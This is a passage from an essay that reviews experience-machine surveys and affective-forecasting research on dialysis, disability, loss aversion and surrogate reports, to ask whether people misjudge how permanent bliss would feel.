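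Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, also asked people for their reasons. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), he put Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and only 13 of them (16 percent) would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the stipulations, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 10 percent seemed to have added features that Nozick never mentioned, for instance by calling the machine scary or unnatural, though the encyclopedia objects that artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. A further 9 percent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a sensible forecast given what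 Nozick wrote.

Even if we discard all of these answers, and those of the 12 percent who gave no informative reason, about 23 students refused on other grounds, more than the 13 who accepted. But Weijers warns that the reasons people write down may not be why they chose as they did, since an unconscious process may have decided first. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help people much in imagining the case as described. In a study by Guido Löhr, also covered by the encyclopedia, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality showed some failure to do so, compared with 39 percent of laypeople. For example, one philosopher said he couldn't plug in because his girlfriend would be sad.

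### Telling people they are already inside

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a paper published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door and explains that the reader's whole life so far has taken place in an experience machine. In the wording quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), he apologises because the company connected the wrong person. The reader can stay in the machine, in which case the company will erase the memory of the conversation, or "go back to your real life".

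De Brigard gave this scenario to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 in each version. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 percent wanted to go back to it. When he told them their real life was in a maximum security prison, 13 percent did, and when he told them they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50 percent did. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, an error called status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still attributes refusals of Nozick's machine to this bias and to risk aversion. The bias also appears in smaller choices. Weijers cites experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 percent took the chance to swap.

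The reversal matters for forecasting because it changes which life is unfamiliar. Someone who has always lived in the machine knows how that feels and has to imagine reality. So a person who refused Nozick's offer because she found the machine hard to picture should be happy to stay in De Brigard's, while one who refused because she values reality should want to leave. The students divided about evenly, which suggests that both kinds of people exist.

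There are problems with reading much more into this result. With 24 students in a group, the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single student. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard did not remove status quo bias but only made it favour the machine. Basil Smith noticed that people who leave would also lose everyone they know. Wanting to keep one's friends can keep people in the machine as easily as out of it, and it isn't obviously a bias. Nozick's defenders could reasonably call it a value, although the friends in De Brigard's machine aren't real.

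### Choosing for a stranger, and taking a pill

Weijers tried to build a case that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. The respondent is asked to imagine that she has tried a machine herself and remembers her experiences there as "vastly more enjoyable and varied", though she sometimes felt grief and had to strive for her goals. She must say what Boris should choose for his own sake, ignoring the effects on his family, friends and society.

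This time 54.5 percent of the students chose the machine. Rowland puts the sample at 82, but Weijers gives 77, which fits the percentage exactly. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) breaks down the increase over Nozick's version. Removing irrelevant features from Nozick's wording accounted for about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for about 12, and Boris's divided past for another 12.

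The 16 points are the best support in these surveys for Rawlette's suspicion that worries about practical details drive some refusals. The shift from choosing for a stranger is harder to explain as a corrected forecast. If people refuse the machine because they expect it to be dull, they should expect it to bore Boris too. The shift may instead occur because people are less attached to Boris's life than to their own, or care less whether he stays in touch with reality. Weijers thinks choosing for a stranger makes people more rational, but it could also make them careless.

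For the 2018 talk he went back to asking people about themselves. He gave 140 American online workers a story in which it was 2062 and they were offered a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet only improved imitations of the people they loved. Forty-two percent thought accepting would be best for them. He then gave 101 people the same story, but added that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own. Acceptance rose to 68 percent.

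Someone who values real friendship and someone who dreads loneliness would both find reality less attractive once their friends had gone. The survey doesn't separate these two motives, because it removed company and real relationships together. Its results do suggest that much of what people call caring about reality is caring about particular people.

In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of participants said they would plug into a brief version of Nozick's machine, but 53 percent said they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so according to the encyclopedia it poses a different question from Nozick's, about whether feelings should suit a person's situation.

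The pill is a more useful comparison for permanent bliss than the machine because, like bliss, the pill separates feeling from circumstances. More people accept the pill than the machine, perhaps because a person who takes it keeps her friends and her ordinary surroundings. Or perhaps they can picture swallowing a pill, but the tank and the electrodes make them uneasy. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people how they expected the pill and the machine to feel.

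### Making the two lives equally happy

Rowland thinks these surveys do not refute Nozick's conclusion. People who value both pleasure and reality may send Boris into the machine because his life there is so much more enjoyable that it outweighs the loss of reality. Far more of De Brigard's students chose the machine over a prison than over Monaco, as we would expect if they cared about reality but would not accept misery for it.

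Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that the pleasures were equal. Half of Boris's best experiences had taken place in each life, neither future would be happier than the other, and the machine would not break down. He gave this version to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 73 of them said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that life inside it would be safer or more pleasant. So some people ignored the stipulations here too, this time in the machine's favour.

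Rowland did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a strict hedonist would say. According to the encyclopedia, this is a serious mistake. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter. This is a good answer to the charge that he created the majority by leaving out that option, but it doesn't solve the encyclopedia's "freebie problem". Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it when they lose nothing by doing so, much as a person might accept a free umbrella on a day when rain is unlikely.

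The survey removes the main forecasting problem, since people only need to accept that two lives feel equally good. It is decent evidence that most people care about something besides feelings, but it doesn't show how much they care. Someone who picks reality when both lives feel equally good might still give it up for permanent bliss.

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends asking which of two lives with identical experiences is better for the person living it, rather than whether anyone would plug in. He thinks the answer gives some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people calculate trade-offs when they say whether they would plug in, so we shouldn't treat their answers as intuitions about what is valuable. That would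 explain why small changes in the story change people's answers so much. Stevenson also objects that Weijers and De Brigard allowed only two answers, so nobody could report being unsure.

### Pleasure with nothing else in it

All the machines in these surveys offer a life, with people to meet and things to do. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that this makes them poor tests of hedonism. Someone might enter Nozick's machine to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy there, so majority support for it wouldn't show that people want only pleasure. Inglis proposes a machine that supplies only pleasure. The people she asked about it widely rejected it, and she concludes that Nozick was right about what most people value.

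Inglis's machine is the closest thing in this literature to permanent bliss, and its rejection is a reason not to read too much into the 54.5 percent who sent Boris into his machine. Those respondents were approving a varied and adventurous life. Boris could seem to have a career and a marriage, whereas a person in Inglis's machine would not even seem to have them. Her result fits the idea that people refuse bliss because of what it leaves out.

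But pure pleasure is also harder to imagine than Boris's adventures, because people can compare it only with pleasures that wore off. One of Muehlhauser's readers insisted that a machine couldn't deliver maximal pleasure unless the pleasure was varied. He openly rejected the stipulation, and others may do so without realising it. Inglis's case therefore isolates hedonism better than Nozick's, but it also makes a mistaken forecast more likely.

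Rawlette's own reactions show how much judgments about permanent bliss depend on how people picture it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, she said that creating machines that do nothing but feel pleasure all day at first struck her as "morally repugnant". She distrusts that intuition because she thinks people cannot imagine how good universal bliss would be. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined the best experience he had ever had, multiplied it, and found the prospect thrilling, though neither of them had learned anything new about how the machines would feel.

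The objection that troubles Rawlette most is that truly caring for another person may have a value that the pleasure it brings doesn't explain. She is drawn to this idea but suspects that it reflects only a strong human preference. She came to suspect this by asking how anyone could know about such a value, not by discovering that she had forecast a feeling wrongly. If even a committed hedonist is drawn to the idea, it is unlikely that everyone who refuses bliss for the sake of other people has failed to imagine the pleasure.

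### An experiment that would tell the two apart

A refusal can depend on both a forecast and a value, so we learn little from a yes or no answer. Suppose Dora gets 40 points a year from the pleasure in her ordinary life and 50 from everything else in it, such as her friends and her work. Permanent bliss would be worth 100. If she forecasts it correctly, she should accept, since 100 is more than 90. But if she half expects to get bored and puts it at 80, she will refuse. Eli gets the same pleasure but values his friends and work at 200, so he refuses whatever he expects bliss to feel like. Both will probably say, truthfully, that they couldn't give up their friends. Nozick's argument is right about Eli, but Dora refuses because of a forecasting error.

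To find out how many people are like Dora, researchers would have to measure people's forecasts and then change them. They could describe permanent bliss to a large group and, before anyone chooses, ask each person how pleasant it would be after a day, a year and thirty years, and how likely they would be to get bored, miss their friends or suffer a malfunction. Anyone who predicted that the pleasure would fade would not have absorbed the stipulation that the bliss is permanent. None of the surveys above collected these ratings.

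The researchers would then give a random half of the group the concrete details that Rawlette asks for. These people might read about a typical morning in the thirtieth year, with an explanation of why the brain doesn't tire and why the person isn't distressed about what she left behind. Everyone would forecast again and choose, with "unsure" and "equally good" among the possible answers. Suppose 80 percent of people refused after the bare description. If the details raised the forecasts to the top of the scale and refusals fell to 30 percent, most refusals would have rested on forecasts. If refusals stayed near 80 percent, Nozick's explanation would be much more plausible.

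The details could change what people object to as well as what they expect. A mother who reads that she would never miss her children may find that worse than missing them. So the researchers would also need to vary the losses while keeping the feelings the same. They could tell some people that they would keep their friends and work, as on Hindriks and Douven's pill, and tell others that they would lose them. People who care only about how they will feel should give the same answer in both cases. The ratings would show whether anyone still expected to feel worse without their friends.

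They would not catch every error. Someone could rate all thirty years correctly and still have only a thin idea of what the ratings meant, like the people in Read and Loewenstein's ice water study who had never tried the water. If she kept refusing after a vivid description, we would know her answer didn't come from expecting boredom or grief, but she might still be underrating a pleasure that nobody has been able to show her.

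## Whether errors about passing events carry over to a state that never fades

Most forecasting studies concern brief events that people soon stop thinking about, such as a team's loss or a rejection letter. Permanent bliss would last for decades, so the nearest evidence comes from people living with lasting conditions. Nearly all of it concerns illness and disability, which are bad conditions, whereas bliss is a good one. But dialysis patients live with the same condition for years, and researchers can ask them how it feels and ask healthy people to guess.

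### Forecasts about dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed need hemodialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. They also have to follow a strict diet. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients who had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

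For a week, all participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments and asked them to rate their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. Before the week began, they also estimated their typical mood, and afterward they recalled their mood during the week. Finally, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life and imagined living it. The patients also imagined never having had kidney disease.

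| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| In the moment | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate of a typical week, before the study week | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Memory of the study week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The moods that dialysis patients and healthy people reported in the moment did not differ significantly. With this many people, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23 points, so any real difference is probably small. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point. They predicted a slightly unpleasant life on dialysis, but the patients reported a slightly pleasant one. People rarely misjudge whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. The patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they had never been ill, predicting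 1.16 when the healthy people were only at 0.83.

Riis and colleagues did not know how the patients had felt before they became ill, so they inferred adaptation from the similarity of the two groups. About a third of the eligible patients took part, although those who declined rated their usual mood about the same. The patients may also have lowered their standards and called less pleasant moods "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in their earlier work the gap between patients and outsiders was larger on scales with well-defined points.

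Riis and colleagues think that healthy people made this error mainly because they failed to foresee adaptation. Focalism could produce the same error, but they cite studies led by Peter Ubel and Jonathan Baron as evidence that it is a less plausible explanation in the case of illness. If so, the diary exercise that improved football fans' forecasts might do little for forecasts about dialysis. Riis and colleagues expect the error to be hard to correct by any method, since even patients who had adapted did not realise how much they had adapted.

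Coleman's review for the Happier Lives Institute describes a similar result for other illnesses. In a study by Walsh and Ayton, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and people with a chronic condition such as diabetes or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy people had expected those with a chronic condition to be at 3.9. The review also covers one of the few groups whose forecasts of a lasting good change researchers have checked. Kidney patients waiting for a transplant predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher, out of 100, a year after the operation, but it rose by only 15.

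### How far people adapt to disability

In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their general happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after their accidents, and remembered it as 4.41 beforehand. They were still above the midpoint of the scale and less unhappy than the researchers had suspected, but they had not recovered. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023), a review by a philosopher, points out that the study is therefore no evidence for a belief many people hold, usually with this study in mind, that someone paralysed in an accident is as happy as before within a couple of years.

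Better evidence comes from surveys that follow the same people for years, because researchers can compare people's answers before and after they become disabled. The economics website Econlib quotes a review by Diener, Lucas and Scollon that describes Lucas's work with two large national surveys. One survey followed people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and about seven years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and showed very little sign of recovering. People with a certified disability of 100 percent reported life satisfaction 1.2 standard deviations lower.

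Other researchers have found more recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people who become disabled regain roughly 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (2023) reports on 9,543 people in a British survey who developed a lasting illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and self-rated health both dropped sharply, and life satisfaction then recovered more than self-rated health.

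People also differ in how well they adapt. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) used a survey of 11,680 people, of whom 307 became disabled. Four years after becoming disabled, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable ones. So someone who knew exactly how far the average person adapts could still forecast her own adaptation badly.

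These surveys seem to conflict with the dialysis study, in which patients were about as happy as healthy people. But the surveys covered different conditions and mostly asked about satisfaction with life, while Riis and colleagues concentrated on mood. (They also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant difference, but with fewer than 50 pairs they could have missed a moderate one.) Both findings can be true. Healthy people's estimates of the patients' mood were off by 1.7 standard deviations, an error large enough that an illness could do lasting harm and outsiders could still exaggerate it. Hiller takes a similar view of disability in general, concluding that it lowers well-being on average, and for a long time, but that disabled people in wealthy countries typically lead good lives.

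People who have just entered a bad situation may overestimate how much they will adapt, the opposite of the error people make when they judge it from outside. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, asked people who had recently lost a limb to rate their well-being and predict it three months ahead. The 32 who answered all the well-being questions started at 56.2 points, expected to reach 63.4 and were at 56.1 three months later. They also expected their general health to improve, but it got slightly worse. In a second study, people recovering from bowel surgery expected to gain about ten points of well-being in a month and gained about four.

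### Lasting causes and lasting feelings

Dialysis and paralysis last, but the feelings they cause can fade. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman suggest that this happens partly because people's attention shifts. A newly paralysed man thinks about his legs constantly, but later he spends much of the day thinking about his job or what is on television. Someone predicting his mood pictures him still thinking about his legs.

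This could not happen in permanent bliss, because the person would feel the pleasure whatever she was thinking about. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, reviewed research on how people get used to foods, erotic images, increases in wealth and better looks after cosmetic surgery. Each of these causes pleasure that can wear off while the cause remains. The research therefore has little bearing on a pleasure that cannot wear off.

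Depression is a closer comparison, since lasting low mood is central to it. Binder and Coad (2013) used more than 100,000 observations from a British household survey to compare how much different health problems reduce happiness. Alcohol and drug abuse had the largest effect, followed by anxiety, depression and other mental illnesses, then stroke and cancer. People are more likely to adapt to paraplegia than to depression, but respondents in a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo, described in Coleman's review, generally predicted the opposite.

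If people expect a lasting bad mood to wear off, they may expect the same of a lasting good one. That would be the opposite of the forecasting error in the dialysis study. But extending the finding from depression to bliss is a guess, because depression does far more than lower someone's mood, and in many cases it lifts.

Recent research has not come much closer to studying a state that never fades. Moeck and colleagues' 2026 study concerned ordinary days and minor unpleasant events. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* (2026), a systematic review, gathers accounts from people who live with a bag for bodily waste. Many describe moving from distress to acceptance, so here too the feeling changed even though the condition was permanent.

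### Which way each error would point

Nobody has tested any of the known forecasting errors on permanent bliss, so the directions of error described below are inferences from other cases. They apply only to forecasts of how bliss would feel, not to refusals based on other values.

Bliss lies at or near the top of any scale of pleasure, which favours underestimation because a forecast has much more room to be too low than too high. If the true rating is 98 out of 100, the largest possible overestimate is 2 points. But this is partly a result of using a bounded scale, and someone could give the right rating and still misjudge what such a life would be worth to her.

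#### Expecting the pleasure to fade

Healthy people failed to foresee how far dialysis patients adapt, but nobody can make that mistake about a state that does not fade. (They could make it about a real implant whose effect wore off.)

People are more likely to go wrong by assuming that bliss will fade, which makes their forecasts too low. Almost everyone has tired of something they enjoyed, and Kahneman and Snell's participants correctly expected to tire of daily ice cream. The students' disregard for parts of Nozick's description suggests that a stipulation does not easily override such experience.

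#### Overestimating the pain of what is lost

Someone who enters permanent bliss gives up her work and her friends, and she may expect to grieve for them. Focalism and immune neglect would both lead her to overestimate that grief, just as they lead people to overestimate the pain of breakups and rejections.

For bliss, however, the argument doesn't depend on her recovering. A person who feels intense pleasure at every moment is not also miserable about her friends, so any grief she predicts for her years in that state is an error by definition. The research on passing events explains why this mistake would be easy to make. Her grief while saying goodbye is real, but it lasts days at most, while the state lasts for life. Riis and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a new condition may picture the change into it instead of the condition itself, and for permanent bliss that change includes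 the farewells.

Research on gambling points the same way. Most people refuse a 50/50 bet unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose, a reluctance economists call loss aversion. This is sensible if losing hurts more than winning pleases, which Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues tested in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006).

Their first study had 54 participants. Some started with $5 and played a computer guessing game, which the researchers had arranged so that each player finished either $4 up or $4 down. Others watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt. These forecasters expected the loss to change their mood more than the gain. Those who predicted their reaction to a loss overestimated how unhappy they would be at every point over the next two minutes. Among the players, the winners were no happier than the losers.

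In the second study, 51 students received $5 and then tossed a coin, gaining $5 more if they won and giving back $3 if they lost. Beforehand, each student predicted how they would feel after either outcome. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and after ten minutes. The winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, while the losers felt better than they had predicted. About half of the students had also predicted what they would be thinking. Those who lost had mostly expected to think about their disappointment, but most actually thought about still being $2 ahead.

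The stakes were tiny and the money came from the experimenters, so losers had an easy consolation. Kermer and colleagues reply that the forecasters knew about this consolation but did not foresee that they would use it. They accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please, and claim only that people will exaggerate the difference. A later review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) cites their study and one from 2014 as finding that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are.

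Losing three dollars is very different from losing a marriage. But people can weigh losses heavily in a choice without feeling them heavily afterwards, and this matters for judgments about bliss. Someone comparing the pleasure of bliss with the life she would give up may count each loss at about twice the weight she would feel. *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026), a theoretical paper about health, similarly proposes that people who expect exercise to feel bad enough don't start, even when they want the benefits and believe they can do it.

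#### Contentment with having no way out

Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like a photograph more when they could not exchange it, and other students did not predict this. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect by following patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy. These operations redirect the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste empties into a bag. Surgeons might be able to reverse the operation for 41 of the patients, while for 30 it was permanent. Whether it can be reversed depends mostly on the patient's anatomy.

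Between one week and six months after leaving hospital, the permanent patients' life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while the reversible patients' fell from 4.44 to 3.95. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), the permanent patients rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the reversible patients fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Smith and colleagues think that people who hope to be rid of a problem put off coming to terms with it.

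The evidence is fragile because 13 of the reversible patients had left the comparison by six months, after having their operations reversed. The 14 who remained were still waiting for a reversal and may have been unhappy about the wait. Peeters and colleagues, whose bowel surgery study seems to have used the same patients, tested for a difference between permanent and reversible patients on a somewhat different measure of well-being and found no sign of one.

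Even if the effect is not real, someone who refuses permanent bliss because she thinks she couldn't stand being trapped is wrong about how it would feel, since the state contains no distress. But feeling content with a bad situation does not make it good, and almost nobody would choose a permanent colostomy over a reversible one.

#### Reasons people might expect too much

The strongest candidate for an error that carries over is oversensitivity to size and length, which *Impact bias or underestimation* reports in people's forecasts about prizes and videos. "Maximal" and "permanent" describe the greatest possible size and length, so the words might make bliss sound better than it would feel.

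It is hard to say how much of this account would apply to bliss as stipulated. A $100 prize causes pleasure, and people can misjudge how much. The description of bliss specifies the pleasure itself, and if that pleasure really is the greatest possible, nobody can overestimate it. People could overestimate bliss if it is merely intense, or if the word "permanent" makes each moment sound better than the same moment in a shorter state. The account also suggests that people could underestimate bliss, because forecasters expect too little from certain outcomes and bliss is guaranteed.

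People may also underrate the life they already have. The healthy people in the dialysis study estimated and remembered their own mood as lower than it was in the moment. Moeck and colleagues' participants expected far more unpleasant feeling in the coming week than they later reported. If ordinary life is better than people think, permanent bliss would improve on it by less than they expect, and someone who accepts bliss to escape a life she thinks is dull may give up more pleasure than she knows. But the error in the dialysis study was small, and any ordinary life would still fall far short of constant intense pleasure.

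#### Weak previews of strong feelings

According to Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, people predict how an event will make them feel by imagining it and noticing how they feel as they do. If they can produce only a faint version of the feeling, their forecast will tend to be too low. A calm person imagining decades of ecstasy is unlikely to feel more than a faint version of it.

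Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe people who underestimate a strong state because they are not in it. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug. But both examples concern wanting, and a person who underestimates a craving might still judge a pleasure correctly. Wilson and Gilbert also consider overestimation more common in general.

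A preview of a feeling is weaker still when the feeling is far in the future. Coleman's review describes work by Kassam and colleagues, who found that people expect a cash prize to feel better today than the same prize would feel later, a belief the researchers called future anhedonia. Most of the pleasure in permanent bliss lies years ahead, whereas the farewells come at the start, so someone with this belief would give the farewells too much weight. She would also underrate the later years of her ordinary life, but by less, because they contain less pleasure.

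### The directions together

In the table, "worse" means the error makes people expect bliss to feel worse than it would, and "better" means the opposite. The confidence column rates how likely the error is to occur for permanent bliss and to have that direction.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Direction for bliss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to foresee adaptation | Riis and colleagues on dialysis; Walsh and Ayton on chronic illness | None, since nothing fades | High, by definition |
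| Expecting pleasure to fade from habit | Greene and colleagues on depression; students who ignored the description of Nozick's machine | Worse | Moderate |
| Focalism and immune neglect about what is lost | Studies of breakups, rejections and football games | Worse | Moderate |
| Overestimating the sting of losses | Kermer and colleagues on small gambles | Worse | Low to moderate |
| Failing to foresee contentment with a final choice | Gilbert and Ebert on photographs and posters; Smith and colleagues on surgery | Worse | Low to moderate |
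| Weak previews of strong or distant feelings | Wilson and Gilbert on cravings; Kassam and colleagues on prizes | Worse | Low |
| Oversensitivity to size and length | *Impact bias or underestimation* on prizes and videos | Better | Low |
| Underrating one's present mood | Riis and colleagues on healthy people | Better, by comparison | Low |

Five rows of the table point to "worse" and two to "better", but the count exaggerates the imbalance. The rows on immune neglect, losses and final choices all rest largely on people's failure to foresee how they will come to terms with things. If that failure doesn't matter for permanent bliss, all three rows are weaker evidence. The errors also differ in size, so one large error could outweigh several small ones. For example, someone overly impressed by the word "permanent" might overrate bliss despite all the other errors in the table.

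The table suggests that people who judge permanent bliss by how they expect it to feel are somewhat more likely to underrate it than to overrate it. This is mostly because some of them don't accept the description and expect the pleasure to fade or grief to accompany it. We can't infer how far off a typical forecast is. Dora refused because she put bliss at 80 when it was worth 100. With better information she might move to 85 and still refuse, since her ordinary life is worth 90 to her.

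No study has compared forecasts of such a state with the experience of it, because nobody has been in one. Researchers could test parts of the table on people with lasting moods. For example, they could ask healthy people to predict how someone with long-term depression will feel each month for a year, then compare the predictions with what patients report at the time. If people consistently expected the low mood to lift sooner than it did, the row on expecting pleasure to fade would have firmer support, although the evidence would still come from an unhappy state that sometimes ends.

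## Whether to trust the forecast before or the verdict after

Gilbert thinks that, where they can, people should ask someone who has had an experience how it feels instead of forecasting their own feelings. A woman who wants to know how much she would enjoy a resort should ask a guest how he is enjoying it. Nobody can give such a report about permanent bliss, but we can ask how much to trust one. Someone in that state would almost certainly praise it, so her verdict might contradict the forecasts of everyone who had refused to join her.

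### Asking a stranger

In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested how well people can predict their enjoyment of an experience from a stranger's report of it. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes their first experiment, in which 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some women predicted how much they would enjoy the date from the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed her date with him. After making her prediction, each woman received the other information too, so they all knew the same things before the date. Predictions based on the stranger's report had errors about half as large as those based on the profile and photograph. The women enjoyed the dates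 more than they had predicted.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to assign them a positive, neutral or negative personality type. Everyone got the negative type, whose description said that their long-term relationships usually end because the partner finds someone more suitable. Half of the students read all three descriptions before predicting how they would feel. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one student from a separate group had felt on getting the negative result, and their errors were 63 percent smaller.

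Most people did not expect this. Three quarters of the speed daters thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84 percent thought it would be the better guide to a future one. Another 63 students, who only heard about the personality experiment, also expected the descriptions to be more useful. According to Time magazine, people still preferred their own predictions even after seeing how inaccurate those predictions tend to be.

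A stranger's report of an event is misleading only to the extent that people react to the event differently. If people's ratings of the same event have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, one stranger's rating will typically miss another person's by about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2, because both ratings vary), and the average of many strangers' ratings will miss by about 10. Someone who relies on her imagination and overestimates her misery by 20 points is further off than either. A single stranger's report would be much less help for something like durian, which people love or hate.

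Gilbert thinks people underrate surrogate reports because they overestimate how unusual they are. Nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and he expects friends and neighbours to agree even more closely than strangers do. But Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues report in *Predicting what we will like* (2015) that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he adds that the surrogate's experience must be recent, because people can say how happy they are now but are bad at remembering how happy they were. The surrogate and the forecaster must also judge by much the same standards. The two experiments met this condition because a five-minute date or a rude personality profile hardly changes what anyone wants from life.

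### Testimony about what nobody can imagine

Surrogate reports offer a way around Paul's argument that people cannot rationally choose an experience they cannot imagine. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how good it is. They have never taken heroin or suffered extreme torture, but the testimony of people who have lets anyone tell roughly how good or bad the experience would be. Someone with no idea what torture is like could still rationally refuse to undergo it for a few dollars.

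When testimony is divided, a person can treat it as odds. If half of the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can give each outcome a probability of 0.5 and decide according to her attitude toward risk.

Paul objects that someone who chooses this way hands the decision over to other people. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a choice can be personal in two senses. A woman can imagine the experience from the inside, or she can aim to satisfy her own desires. They think only the second is relevant to authenticity, and she can pursue her own desires using other people's reports.

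In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) makes a similar case through a conversation in a Singapore bar with a vampire who offers to convert him. Bloom defends L. A. Paul's view and the vampire attacks it. They discuss Paul's example of Sally, who is sure that a child would make her happy and then reads that children make people unhappy. According to Paul, this evidence shows only how other people have felt on average. The vampire answers that everything Sally knows about antibiotics also comes from other people, and we would think she was mad to refuse antibiotics for that reason. The vampire adds that Sally should rely on other people's reports most of all for experiences she can't imagine, since she has no good alternative.

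Even so, Sally would need reports from the right people. Bloom cites a comparison of 22 countries in which parents were happier than childless couples in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia and Britain, with the largest drop in the United States. She would also have to ask the right question, because parents tend to report more meaning in their lives than childless people do, even in research where they are no happier.

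### The vampires recommend it

Paul uses vampires to show what testimony leaves out. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all done it and say it is the best thing ever. Bloom quotes a passage from Paul's book that adds a neighbour who was a vegetarian and practised Buddhism before a vampire bit her against her will. She now loves being a vampire too.

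The vampires may be sincere. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees with Bloom that people should listen to evidence about what will make them happiest. But she thinks that conversion itself may make the converts approve, in which case nobody has an independent way to check whether it was right for them. If everyone who had a frontal lobotomy were happy afterwards, she argues, experts could correctly predict that the next patient would be happy too, but this would not be a good reason to have one. A human who hears the vampires' praise learns that vampires like being vampires, but not whether she should become one.

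Bloom's vampire replies that people's preferences change all the time, and that this is often welcome. If a man who dislikes jazz could take a course that would make him love it, his present dislike would be a silly reason not to take it. She also dismisses the idea that the convert would be somebody else, since someone who believed that wouldn't worry about what conversion would be like for him.

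The vampire eventually accepts Bloom's one remaining objection. Bloom thinks it is wrong to treat people as food, and someone who believes her moral views are correct should not want to lose them. Losing a moral view is different from acquiring a taste for jazz, and permanent bliss could change both tastes and moral views. A woman who enters it may lose interest in opera, which is no great loss if she is happier without it. She may also stop caring whether her daughter is well. Assuring her that she won't mind doesn't answer her objection, because not minding is part of what she objects to.

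Dougherty and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They point out that standard decision theory uses a person's present preferences and gives no guidance on how much her future ones should count. They consider this a familiar difficulty, unrelated to whether an experience is imaginable. That seems right, but it means their defence of testimony works best for experiences that don't change people's preferences. Unanimous praise for their mystery box is excellent evidence for the next person who looks inside, but the vampires' unanimous praise is a reason for suspicion because becoming a vampire changes what a person prefers.

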